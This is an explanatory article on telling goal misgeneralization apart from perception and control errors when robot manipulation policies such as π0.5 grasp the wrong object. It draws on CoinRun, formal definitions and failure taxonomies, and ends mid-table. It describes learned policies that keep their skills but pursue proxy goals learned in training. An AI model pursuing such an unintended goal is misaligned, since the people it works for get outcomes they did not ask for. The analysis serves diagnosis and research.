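# Telling robot goal misgeneralization apart from perception and control errors

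## A robot picks up the wrong object: three possible causes

Robot manipulation is the use of robot arms to grasp, move and place objects. In much current research, a learned program called a policy controls the arm. It turns camera images, the robot's joint states and usually a written instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) describes a policy that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Policies also make a puzzling kind of mistake, in which the arm acts competently on the wrong object.

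A red mug and a blue mug stand side by side on a table. A person tells the robot, "pick up the red mug". The arm moves smoothly to the blue mug, closes its gripper and lifts. The red mug is the target, the object named in the instruction. The blue mug is a distractor, any other object the robot could act on instead. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and a video of it shows which mug the robot lifted but not why. The policy may have directed its movement at the wrong thing (a goal error), failed to register what or where the mugs were (a perception error), or headed for the red mug and strayed off course (a control error).

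### From instruction to movement

Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough behind today's policies to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model for text and images trained to generate robot actions directly. Policies of this type are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model, which already connects words with pictures, and training it further to output robot actions.

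Most of that further training is imitation. A dataset $D$ holds demonstrations, and each of them pairs an observation $o_t$ (camera images and joint positions at time $t$) and an instruction $\ell$ with the movements that followed. Black and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights and $a_{t:t+H}$ for an action chunk, a short run of consecutive movements that the policy outputs in one go. Training shifts the weights until the demonstrated movements become as probable as possible given the images and the instruction. Nothing in the formula represents what the movement was for. If a set of weights reproduces the demonstrator's reach, it scores well, whichever feature of the input it relies on.

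π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the VLA that much of the diagnostic research examines. One likely reason is access: Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) points readers to a public code repository for π0.5 and its predecessor π0, whereas customers reach the company's latest models through a hosted service.

Like many VLAs, π0.5 has two parts. The backbone, a pretrained vision-language model called PaliGemma, processes images and text. Its image encoder has 400 million parameters and its language model 2.6 billion, according to Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). The action expert, a much smaller network of 300 million parameters, turns the result into movements. The two run in step, layer by layer, and the action expert can draw on what the backbone has computed so far through a mechanism called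 attention. The newer π0.7 keeps this division, with a language model of four billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

Given a command such as "put the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate". Its action expert then takes ten steps to refine random numbers into a chunk of 50 actions. It learned to do this by flow matching, in which developers blend a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$ and train the network to predict $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The trained model sends target positions to the arms and gripper 50 times a second, so one chunk covers about a second of motion. Simple controllers drive the joints toward those targets, without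 a separate planner or collision check.

### What each cause would mean for the mug

Suppose the robot took the mug on the left in every demonstration, and the blue mug, which is the wrong one, is there today. A policy with a goal error may detect both mugs correctly and have no trouble gripping them, yet still reach for the one on the left. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar case in which a policy that had already selected the wrong target went on to track a displaced object, so camera images were still guiding its movements. The paper cautions that training may nonetheless have changed the policy's visual representations, so good tracking does not prove good recognition.

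A perception error occurs earlier, when the policy registers the scene. In poor light, the policy may represent the two mugs almost identically, or it may register the red mug as being where the blue one is. Its reach would then have been correct if the scene had matched what it registered.

In a control error, the robot aims for the red mug, but the gripper comes down a few centimeters to one side and closes on the neighboring mug. The clean lift counts against this explanation, unless the mugs nearly touch, because control errors more often result in a slipped grasp or a dropped object.

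*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a system for fetching a user's own belongings that made both perception and control errors. The system highlights the user's object in the camera image before the vision-language-action model acts. In some failures, the matching step highlighted a lookalike, and the robot went to it. In others, the robot approached the correctly highlighted object but failed at a tight grasp or collided with clutter.

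The distinction matters because the three causes need different remedies. A perception error calls for a sharper or better placed camera, or more training of the image encoder. The natural remedy for a control error is more demonstrations of difficult grasps. Neither approach helps much if the policy identifies and grasps objects well but reaches for the wrong mug. That policy needs different training data, or perhaps a differently worded instruction.

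Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show how specific the change in data has to be. They trained π0 further on demonstrations from a real robot arm with two cameras. One viewpoint always came with one object and its instruction, and the other viewpoint with a different object and instruction. When they then gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the policy carried out the first instruction, because it had tied the task to the camera angle. The researchers fixed this by adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer determined the task. Success on the unfamiliar combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the wrong-task behavior disappeared. With more recordings of only the original two pairings, the camera angle would still have predicted the task just as well.

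*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar repair on a task where a robot must pull a book off a shelf. The robot should pull horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top, but in the demonstrations each motion appeared mostly with one background color. Against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy's success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

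*Real2Sim2Real for Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026) treats a policy that grasps well but selects the wrong object as deficient in combining language and vision, not in control. For the mug, this is a sensible reason not to spend the next month on grasping practice. But a deficiency in "combining language and vision" could mean either that the policy cannot tell the mugs apart or that it can but goes left anyway, and these two problems need different repairs.

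### No labeled part to inspect

The cause would be easier to find in a classical robot pipeline, where one program detects the objects, another plans the motion, and another executes the grasp. An engineer can read what each program passed to the next. If the detector had labeled the blue mug "red mug", the engineer would know that the error was in perception. *TiPToP* (2026) is a recent modular system whose builders can trace each failure to a module, which they say is difficult with an end-to-end policy. Some newer systems in which a language model directs the robot also leave a readable record. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses execution traces to explain failures, and *RoboARC* (2026) can count a perception error whenever the position an agent reports for an object is more than 1 cm off.

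π0.5 is end-to-end. A single network maps images and text to target positions, and no component in it carries the label "goal", "perception" or "control". Wulff and Cangelosi stress that neither π0.5 nor NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the other VLA they studied, has a dedicated module for grounding, the matching of words to things in the image. Grounding emerges, to the extent that it does, from what the backbone learned in training.

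In π0.5, the choice between the red mug and the blue one could arise in the backbone, in the action expert, or in the information passed between them. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the action expert can use the instruction by two routes: through image representations that the instruction has already influenced, or directly from the text. The architecture therefore does not support assigning perception errors to the backbone and control errors to the action expert.

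The subtask that π0.5 writes before moving gives limited evidence about the cause. If the text reads "pick up the blue mug", the mistake came before the action expert computed any movement, though either a misperceived color or a misread command could have caused it. If it reads "pick up the red mug" and the arm lifts the blue one, all three causes are still possible, because the action expert processes the images again when it generates the movement. It may locate the red mug wrongly, follow a habit, or miss.

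### Success for the wrong reason

Even frequent success is poor evidence of which goal a policy has learned, because regularities in the demonstrations can make different goals produce the same behavior.

If the red mug stood on the left in every demonstration, "go to the red mug" and "go to the left" prescribe identical movements throughout the training data, and the imitation objective scores them equally. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) formalizes the general problem using $u$ for the features that should determine the action $a$, such as an object's shape and position, and $v$ for a feature that merely accompanies them, such as a background texture. The ideal policy satisfies $P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$, so $v$ makes no difference once $u$ is known. If $u$ and $v$ vary together in the demonstrations, and $v$ is easier to learn, training may produce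 a policy that depends on $v$. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The shortcut does no visible harm until someone moves the mugs. This difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift, and it can be as small as swapping the positions of the same two mugs on the same table. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data reduces the problem only when it introduces the relevant variation.

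Policies can learn shortcuts from robot datasets because demonstrations are laborious to collect and each setting tends to include only a few tasks. A kitchen counter with six objects permits many instructions, but the recordings may cover only two of them, in which case the counter's appearance already predicts what to do. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs in simulated scenes like this, with instructions that named an object other than the one the policies had learned to handle there. On average, the gripper touched the named object in 39.0% of attempts. When the researchers removed the familiar object and kept the instructions the same, the figure rose to 64.4%. The familiar object had been drawing the arm away, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the gripper still failed to touch the named object in more than a third of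 attempts after it was removed.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026), a study from Naver Labs, comes even closer to the mug example. A simulated arm had to pick one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a marker or a mug. In one experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions of the table during training, with the other two held back for testing. The policy, a small VLA called SmolVLA, had therefore seen every object and every region, but not every combination. It grasped the right object in 44% of attempts on familiar combinations and in none on new ones. In the study's harder settings, where objects were scattered more widely, most failures looked as fluent as the lifting of the blue mug, with the arm making smooth, confident grasping motions toward seemingly arbitrary places.

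A control error is unlikely to explain the fall to zero, since the arm had practiced reaching into all of those regions. The result does not distinguish between the other two causes. SmolVLA may have detected the mug in its new place and gone to an old place anyway. That would be goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Or it may have made a perception error because it never learned to recognize a mug by its appearance, since the region was enough to locate the mug in training.

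Zhang and colleagues found signs of both possibilities in closely related policies. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Fang and colleagues report that π0.5 normally succeeds 98.2% of the time on LIBERO's object-picking tasks. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the target with another object, π0.5 closed its gripper on the target in only 42 of 200 attempts and usually returned to where the target had stood in training. Yet its attention from the object's name to the image had followed the object to its new position. In π0, which was built from the same vision-language model and returned to the same wrong place, this attention had not followed the object.

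## What it means for a robot policy to have the wrong goal

The idea of goal misgeneralization comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, where a policy keeps its skills in new conditions, from capability failure, where the policy does nothing sensible.

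Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin at the far end. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of their paper, describes the experiment. The researchers trained a policy on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random positions. The policy still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly ignoring the coin. In training, only the coin had earned a reward, but running to the end had always led to it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels, policies failed this way less often.

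Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also tested the policy with the coin made invisible. The policy earned almost the same reward as before, so it had presumably been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. This shows that the coin had little effect on where the policy went. It doesn't show whether the network detected the coin and ignored it, which in a robot would be a goal error, or never detected it, which would be a perception error.

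Even "get to the end of the level" describes the goal only loosely. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times the policy reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behavior better. Yet the critic, a companion network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin. For the robot in the mug example, "go to the blue mug", "go to the mug on the left" and "go to that spot on the table" are also different goals, and a single rollout is consistent with all three.

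### Agents and devices

If any behavior could count as pursuing some goal, the distinction between the two failures would be meaningless. To avoid this, the 2021 draft uses the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Koch and colleagues say a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This definition excludes a policy that acts at random. It also rules out defining a policy's goal as "do exactly what this policy does", because that description predicts nothing new.

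The 2022 version replaces the judgment of usefulness with a calculation, taken from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), *Agents and Devices*. The calculation compares two accounts of an observed path $\tau$. The agent account supposes that the system has a goal and takes efficient steps toward it, apart from some random missteps. The device account supposes that the system follows fixed reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". Each account averages over many candidates, because the observer does not know which goal or which set of reactions is the right one:

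$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}\eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}\eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over goals, $d$ ranges over sets of reactions, and $\eta$ gives each candidate its prior weight. If the observer initially considers the two accounts equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)/(p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau))$. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the agent account predicts its behavior better than the device account does.

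Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led efficiently to the goal's position in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculation gave these a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, the same as for paths to the goal's new position. Other paths imitated a policy that had memorized one route. From an unfamiliar starting square, this policy moved at random and followed the route only if it happened to cross it. The calculation gave these paths a probability of about 0.07.

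An arm that reaches efficiently for the blue mug from any starting position would also score as an agent, even if it did so because the policy had registered the mug as red. The candidate goals in the calculation are places on the grid, and no candidate policy is mistaken about where things are. The criterion therefore separates coherent failures from incoherent ones, but it groups coherent perception errors with goal errors. The paper describes other limits, including that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A robot arm working from camera images is a much larger problem than a grid.

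### When training cannot tell two goals apart

In CoinRun, running to the end of the level was a proxy goal, one that called for the same behavior as the intended goal in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the idea precisely. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under goal $R$ in a particular layout $\theta$. The layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

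$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the true goal is "fetch the red mug" and the proxy is "fetch the mug on the left". A table with the red mug on the left is a non-distinguishing layout because fetching that mug meets both goals. Swapping the mugs makes the layout distinguishing, meaning that some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount $C$. Goal misgeneralization is a danger when distinguishing layouts make up a small share $\alpha$ of training and a large share $\beta$ of later use.

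The paper's first theorem shows how small $\alpha$ has to be. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing layouts and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may end with this policy, which will lose more than $\beta C$ on average in later use. This outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because the policy that training produces depends on which solutions the learning method tends to favor.

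In the accompanying experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese or opened chests in mazes. With ordinary training, the policies in two of the tasks misgeneralized until roughly 10% of the training layouts were distinguishing. In a third task, the threshold was about 1%. The paper also studies a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the layouts where the policy's reward falls furthest below what was attainable. Minimizing this worst-case shortfall prevents goal misgeneralization in theory, and it helped in most of the experiments. In the task with chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how much reward was attainable.

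Robot demonstrations can be worse than the rare-exception case, because $\alpha$ is zero if the red mug always stood on the left. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the layout, although the paper extends its results to policies that observe only part of it. This assumption is reasonable in a study of goals, but it excludes policies that mistake one mug for the other.

### What changes when robots learn by imitation

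Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization and capability failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a program learns to reproduce given answers. When an image classifier labels a husky "wolf", its only output is one wrong word, from which we cannot tell whether any skill is intact. Shah and colleagues discuss a classifier that was trained on wolf pictures that all contained snow, and that then labeled an animal "wolf" whenever there was snow. They say this can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Most engineers would call it a perception problem, and it is hard to see how observing more of the classifier's answers would show either interpretation to be wrong.

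Imitation learning is supervised learning in this sense, with the demonstrated movement as the given answer. But a robot's behavior provides more evidence than a one-word label. At 50 target positions a second, a ten-second reach consists of 500 outputs, which have to fit together for the gripper to close around a mug. A neat grasp of the wrong mug is therefore good evidence that the policy can still reach and grip, but not that it can recognize the mugs. So the remark applies only partly to robots. We can often distinguish a control error from the other two causes by watching a rollout, but goal and perception errors are as hard to tell apart as they are in the classifier.

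Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. In new conditions, the system's behavior must be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with some other goal, and the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. Their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the system to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

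They illustrate it with a toy program that books flights for a user called Alice and learns from her past choices, much as a robot learns from demonstrations. The program looks for weights on price, number of stops and night travel that would explain what she booked. Two bookings are consistent with many possible weightings, and the program settles on one that favors expensive night flights, although Alice dislikes both. It reads each flight's price and departure time directly, so misperception cannot explain the error. A robot policy has to extract the color and position of a mug from pixels, so when it fails in the same way, misperception is always another possible explanation.

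Under the capability requirement, a policy that cannot tell red from blue even after some tuning is not capable of fetching the red mug, so its mistake is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. But tuning can create the ability it was supposed to reveal. A handful of demonstrations with the mugs swapped might get the policy to use a color distinction it already had, or might teach it the distinction. Likewise, Xing and colleagues used extra demonstrations to repair a policy that had tied its task to the camera angle, but their success does not show what the policy could recognize beforehand.

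### One movement, two explanations

Suppose a robot arm is asked for the red mug, which is on the right, but goes left, where the blue mug is. The policy's movement depends on the goal it pursues, $g$, and on the scene as it perceives it, $\hat s$. The arm goes left if $g$ is "blue mug" and $\hat s$ is correct, but also if $g$ is "red mug" and $\hat s$ has the colors swapped, so an observer who sees only the movement cannot tell which of the two happened.

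Psychologists and computer scientists face the same problem when they model how people read each other's minds. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together from a series of actions. For a single movement $a$ in a scene $s$, it comes down to

$$P(g,\hat s\mid a)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(\hat s\mid s)\,P(a\mid g,\hat s)$$

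The last factor, the probability of the movement, is equal for the two pairs. Only the first two factors, which express how common wrong goals and wrong perceptions are in general, can favor one pair over the other. The study then simplifies its model by assuming that the person knows the true state of the world. Someone diagnosing a robot cannot assume the same about the robot, because that would rule out perception errors in advance.

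The general problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the same behavior can be optimal under different rewards, and that every behavior is optimal under a constant reward. Observing the system in new situations can distinguish many of these rewards, provided that the system always acts optimally. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the corresponding uncertainty about a system's model of the world, and asks what the system might do in new conditions when its past behavior is consistent with more than one such model.

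Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimal behavior, which makes the problem much harder. They treat a policy $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ applied to a reward $R$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner covers every step from reward to action, including mistakes and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. A planner that minimizes $-R$ also produces exactly the same behavior as one that maximizes $R$.

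According to the paper, preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one and some absurd pairs are simpler. More testing does not help either, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the policy would do in every situation.

The mug example also has a reversed pair of policies. One recognizes colors correctly but always pursues the mug whose color was not named. The other pursues the named mug but consistently mistakes red for blue and blue for red. When choosing between these two mugs, the policies behave the same way for every instruction and arrangement. Few engineers would seriously consider the first policy as an explanation, because no demonstration would have taught it to go to the opposite mug. That judgment is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the training data, not on the robot's movements.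 Engineers can also examine the network, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior.

### Working through the mug example

Less perverse explanations do make different predictions. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an engineer initially considers a goal error, a perception error and a control error equally likely. When asked for the red mug, the robot neatly grasps the blue one, which has a probability of 0.8 under a goal error, 0.8 under a perception error and 0.05 under a control error. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each cause is its old probability times the probability of the observation under that cause, divided by the sum of these products for all three causes. The sum here is $\tfrac13(0.8+0.8+0.05)=0.55$, so the new probability of a goal error is $0.267/0.55\approx0.485$.

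The engineer then leaves the mugs where they are and asks for the blue one. This is a counterfactual instruction, meaning a different request in an unchanged scene. The arm reaches for the blue mug again.

| Cause | At the start | Chance of a neat grasp of the blue mug when asked for red | After the first request | Chance of reaching for the blue mug when asked for blue | After both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
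| Goal error: a fixed pull toward the blue mug | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.9 | 0.897 |
| Perception error: the colors are swapped | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Control error: the arm drifts to the left | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The result of the first request nearly rules out a control error but leaves a perception error and a wrong goal equally likely. The second request distinguishes them because a policy that confuses the two colors should now go to the red mug. The robot instead did as it was told, which is stronger evidence of a wrong goal than the first result.

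The figure of 0.05 for a control error in the second test is based on a steady drift, which would carry the gripper past the blue mug on the left. If the arm had slipped only once, the policy would probably reach the blue mug when asked for it. Raising the figure to 0.9 lowers the probability of a goal error only from 0.90 to 0.85, because the neat grasp had already made a control error unlikely. The starting probabilities matter more. An engineer who initially thought a perception error three times as likely as either of the other causes would end up with a 0.75 probability of a goal error.

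The result also depends on which perception error the engineer considers. A policy that cannot tell the mugs apart might reach for the blue one half the time, whatever the instruction. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, the probability of a goal error after the second request rises only to about 0.64. Further requests would help if the policy chose at random each time. Four requests for the blue mug, all followed by a reach for it, would raise the probability to about 0.91.

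However, a policy that cannot tell the mugs apart might always take the mug on the left, rather than choose at random, because that was correct in training. If the blue mug is on the left, this policy would reach for it about as reliably as one that recognizes both colors but has the wrong goal, and repeating the request would not distinguish the two policies. Swapping the mugs would show whether the arm follows the blue mug or keeps reaching left. If it keeps reaching left, the engineer still does not know whether the policy can recognize the red mug.

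### Cases that do not fit neatly

Some policies ignore the instruction altogether. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a simple check for this, in which researchers put one object on a table and asked for a different one, with 20 rollouts for every combination. <br>

The study, *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), found that VLAs trained further on robot data grasped almost unconditionally. *APT* (2026) describes an earlier system, BayesVLA, that suggests a way to express the problem. By Bayes' rule, a policy can be split into two factors:

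$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\;\propto\;p(a\mid o)\,p(\ell\mid a,o)$$

The first factor is the probability of a movement given the image alone, and the second measures how well the instruction fits that movement. If the second factor is the same for every movement, the instruction has no effect and the arm's movement depends only on the image.

The goal "grasp whatever is there" matches the intended goal when each training scene comes with one task, and it predicts the arm's behavior well. By Langosco and colleagues' criterion, the policy shows goal misgeneralization as long as this goal is among the candidates. By Shah and colleagues' definition, whether it does depends on whether brief tuning would get the policy to follow instructions. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* attributes the grasping regardless of instructions to training that gradually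 distorts the backbone's link between words and images. If that link is badly damaged, the policy lacks the capability to follow instructions, and the failure is not goal misgeneralization.

Other policies respond to the instruction but not to its full meaning. Suppose every training table held a single mug, so that the word "red" was redundant. The policy may have learned to treat "pick up the red mug" as "pick up the mug", and given two mugs, it may take either. Emukpere and colleagues warn that high success rates can hide policies that ignore redundant words. Koch and colleagues found a similar failure in one of their maze experiments, which involved no language. They trained a policy to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a red gem and a yellow star, and it almost always went to the star. Both failures count as goal misgeneralization on the two behavioral definitions if the policy could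 readily learn the missing distinction. A policy that confuses "mug" with "bowl" despite clear contrasts in its demonstrations would fail in training too, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization.

Misread instructions are also hard to assign to just one of the three causes. The policy may perceive both mugs correctly and move the arm well, yet misinterpret the words. This is a goal error because the policy's behavior is directed at something other than what the person asked for, but better language data might be enough to fix it.

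A memorized trajectory is harder to classify. Koch and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it learning algorithms tend to memorize sequences of actions. Their later grid calculation accordingly classed a memorized route as the work of a device. But the scripted policy moved at random when it was off its route, whereas a robot can carry out a memorized reach fluently and close its gripper on whatever is there. Starting the arm from a different position can help show which account fits. If the arm still converges on the old spot, "go to that spot" predicts its movement, which supports the agent account. If it repeats the same motion and ends up somewhere else, the device account fits better. The first policy could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, and so could the second if the definition is read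 generously, since "make this motion" can also be described as a task. Experiments that alter a policy's activations give more direct evidence of whether it has stored a trajectory.

The last case is a policy that represents a distinction without using it. Its backbone may represent the red and blue mugs differently while its action expert produces the same reach for both. Zhang and colleagues' finding about π0.5 hints at something similar: when an object was moved, attention from its name followed it to the new place, but the arm went to the old one. This case most clearly meets Shah and colleagues' definition, because a policy that already represents the difference should need little tuning to act on it. Langosco and colleagues' criterion cannot distinguish this policy from one that never represented the difference, since the two behave identically.

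Whether the policy "registers the scene correctly" now depends on which part of the network is meant. The failure is a goal error if perception only requires the information to exist somewhere in the network, but it is closer to a perception error if the information must also reach the part that generates movement. Neither label is specific enough to identify the repair, because a better camera or image encoder would supply information that the policy already has.

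### Whether the policy has a goal at all

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter notion, internally represented goals. These include explicitly learned reward models and learned representations that play a similar role without being labeled as such. On this view, a policy that reaches smoothly for the wrong mug has the wrong goal only if something in the network represents that outcome and steers the movements toward it. Of the cases above, a memorized motion and an unconditional grasp are the least likely to qualify.

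One can reasonably go further and argue that such a policy has no goal at all, since the imitation objective refers only to movements and not to outcomes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system in their framework can be interpreted as acting on goals and beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. Several interpretations usually fit the same system, and each combines a goal with a supposed environment in a way that is hard to separate. If every system has a goal in this sense, having one does not distinguish a robot policy from anything else. McGregor and colleagues accept this point, since they regard the intentional description as a perspective an observer can choose to take, not a property of the system.

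One of Orseau and colleagues' examples seems to support the skeptic. A simulated object moved in straight lines and turned whenever it met a wall, and the device account predicted its path far better than the agent account. However, the only candidate goals were four colored balloons, so the comparison didn't test whether the object's goal was to avoid walls. The result shows that the object was not heading for a balloon, but it is weaker evidence that the object had no goal.

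The same paper gives a contrasting example, in which a purely reactive network can merit a description in terms of goals. AlphaGo's policy network can play the board game go at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a great deal. For a robot policy with billions of weights, "it goes to the mug on the left" is useful for the same reasons, although "if there is a mug on the left, reach left" is just as short and mentions no goal.

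The two descriptions predict different behavior when something gets in the way. An engineer could test this by putting a box between the gripper and the left mug, or by nudging the mug as the fingers close. If the arm goes around the box and follows the mug, the goal description predicts this behavior and the simple rule does not. If the arm pushes into the box and the fingers close on air, the behavior is better described as a habit.

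## Failure reports and the labels people assign

Few published evaluations include a test like the box in front of the mug. Most report a success rate, the share of rollouts that leave the objects where the instruction specified. This measure counts lifting the blue mug and dropping the red one as the same failure.

Long tasks often earn partial credit. BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household chores, splits each chore into $N$ conditions on the final scene and computes

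$$Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds at the end and 0 otherwise. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, describe a robot that had to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It left the door open and scored 0.75, although it had also dropped a mixer along the way. The score depends only on where things end up, so it can show which part of a chore went wrong but not why. To learn more, researchers watch recordings of the failures and sort them into categories.

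### How different studies classify a wrong object

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model to detect and explain robot failures. Their set of categories, an early one, has seven types: the gripper fails to close, the object slips, the gripper goes to the wrong position, it turns to the wrong angle, it fails to turn at all, the robot performs steps in the wrong order, or it acts on the wrong object. In their example of the last type, which is nearly the mug case, a robot told to pick up the red cup picks up a green one. The definition requires only that the object does not match the instruction, so it covers a policy that pursues the green cup, a policy that mistakes green for red, and even a gripper that strays to a neighboring cup.

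*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a later failure detector and classifies "wrong object manipulated" in two ways. It is a planning failure if the written plan names the wrong object, and an execution failure if the plan is right but the robot handles something else. This division is useful for the system tested in the paper, in which a language model writes the plan and a separate policy carries it out. But as with the subtask that π0.5 writes before it moves, reading the plan is not enough to determine the cause.

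*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested how well policies follow spatial descriptions on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. Its nine failure modes distinguish choosing the wrong kind of object from choosing the wrong object of the right kind. A robot makes the second error if it should move the upside-down white cup but takes the upright one beside it. After each failed rollout, an evaluator noted what the robot did and the apparent cause. The researchers later used these notes to assign each failure to the mode they judged most directly responsible.

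Rasouli and colleagues asked eight robotics experts to review 500 recordings of a policy built on π0.5 attempting 50 household chores, ten times each. The researchers then grouped the failures into ten categories. These include "semantic confusion", in which the robot confuses objects, and "task confusion", in which it mixes up chores, for example by putting a chicken on the shoe rack. A recording shows only which object the robot handled, not whether the policy mistook one object for another, as the word "confuses" implies.

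Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, have no failure category for choosing the wrong object, although one of their four tasks is to put a pink block on a plate and remove the other blocks. If a robot chooses the wrong block, that error has to be labeled as unstable grasping, repeated movements, imprecise alignment or "state mismatch". The last seems closest. It covers cases where the policy's actions don't match the real situation, such as when it carries on as if it held an object after a failed grasp. The researchers class state mismatch as a "semantic" failure, a group that includes both misunderstanding the scene and misunderstanding the task, so the label doesn't separate perception errors from goal errors.

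The most detailed attempt to include causes is Zhang, Qi and Zheng's *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025). They tested four policies on a two-armed robot and also tested two of them in simulation. Some of their failure categories describe what the robot did, such as dropping an object too early or failing to follow the instruction. Others describe what went wrong inside the policy, such as "perception misalignment" or "language grounding gaps".

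A neat grasp of the wrong mug would therefore receive quite different labels in the six studies:

| Study | How the label comes about | Likely label for a neat grasp of the wrong mug |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Software creates the failure and labels it | Wrong target object |
| Pacaud and colleagues | Mostly the same, with some labeling by hand | Wrong object manipulated, under planning or execution |
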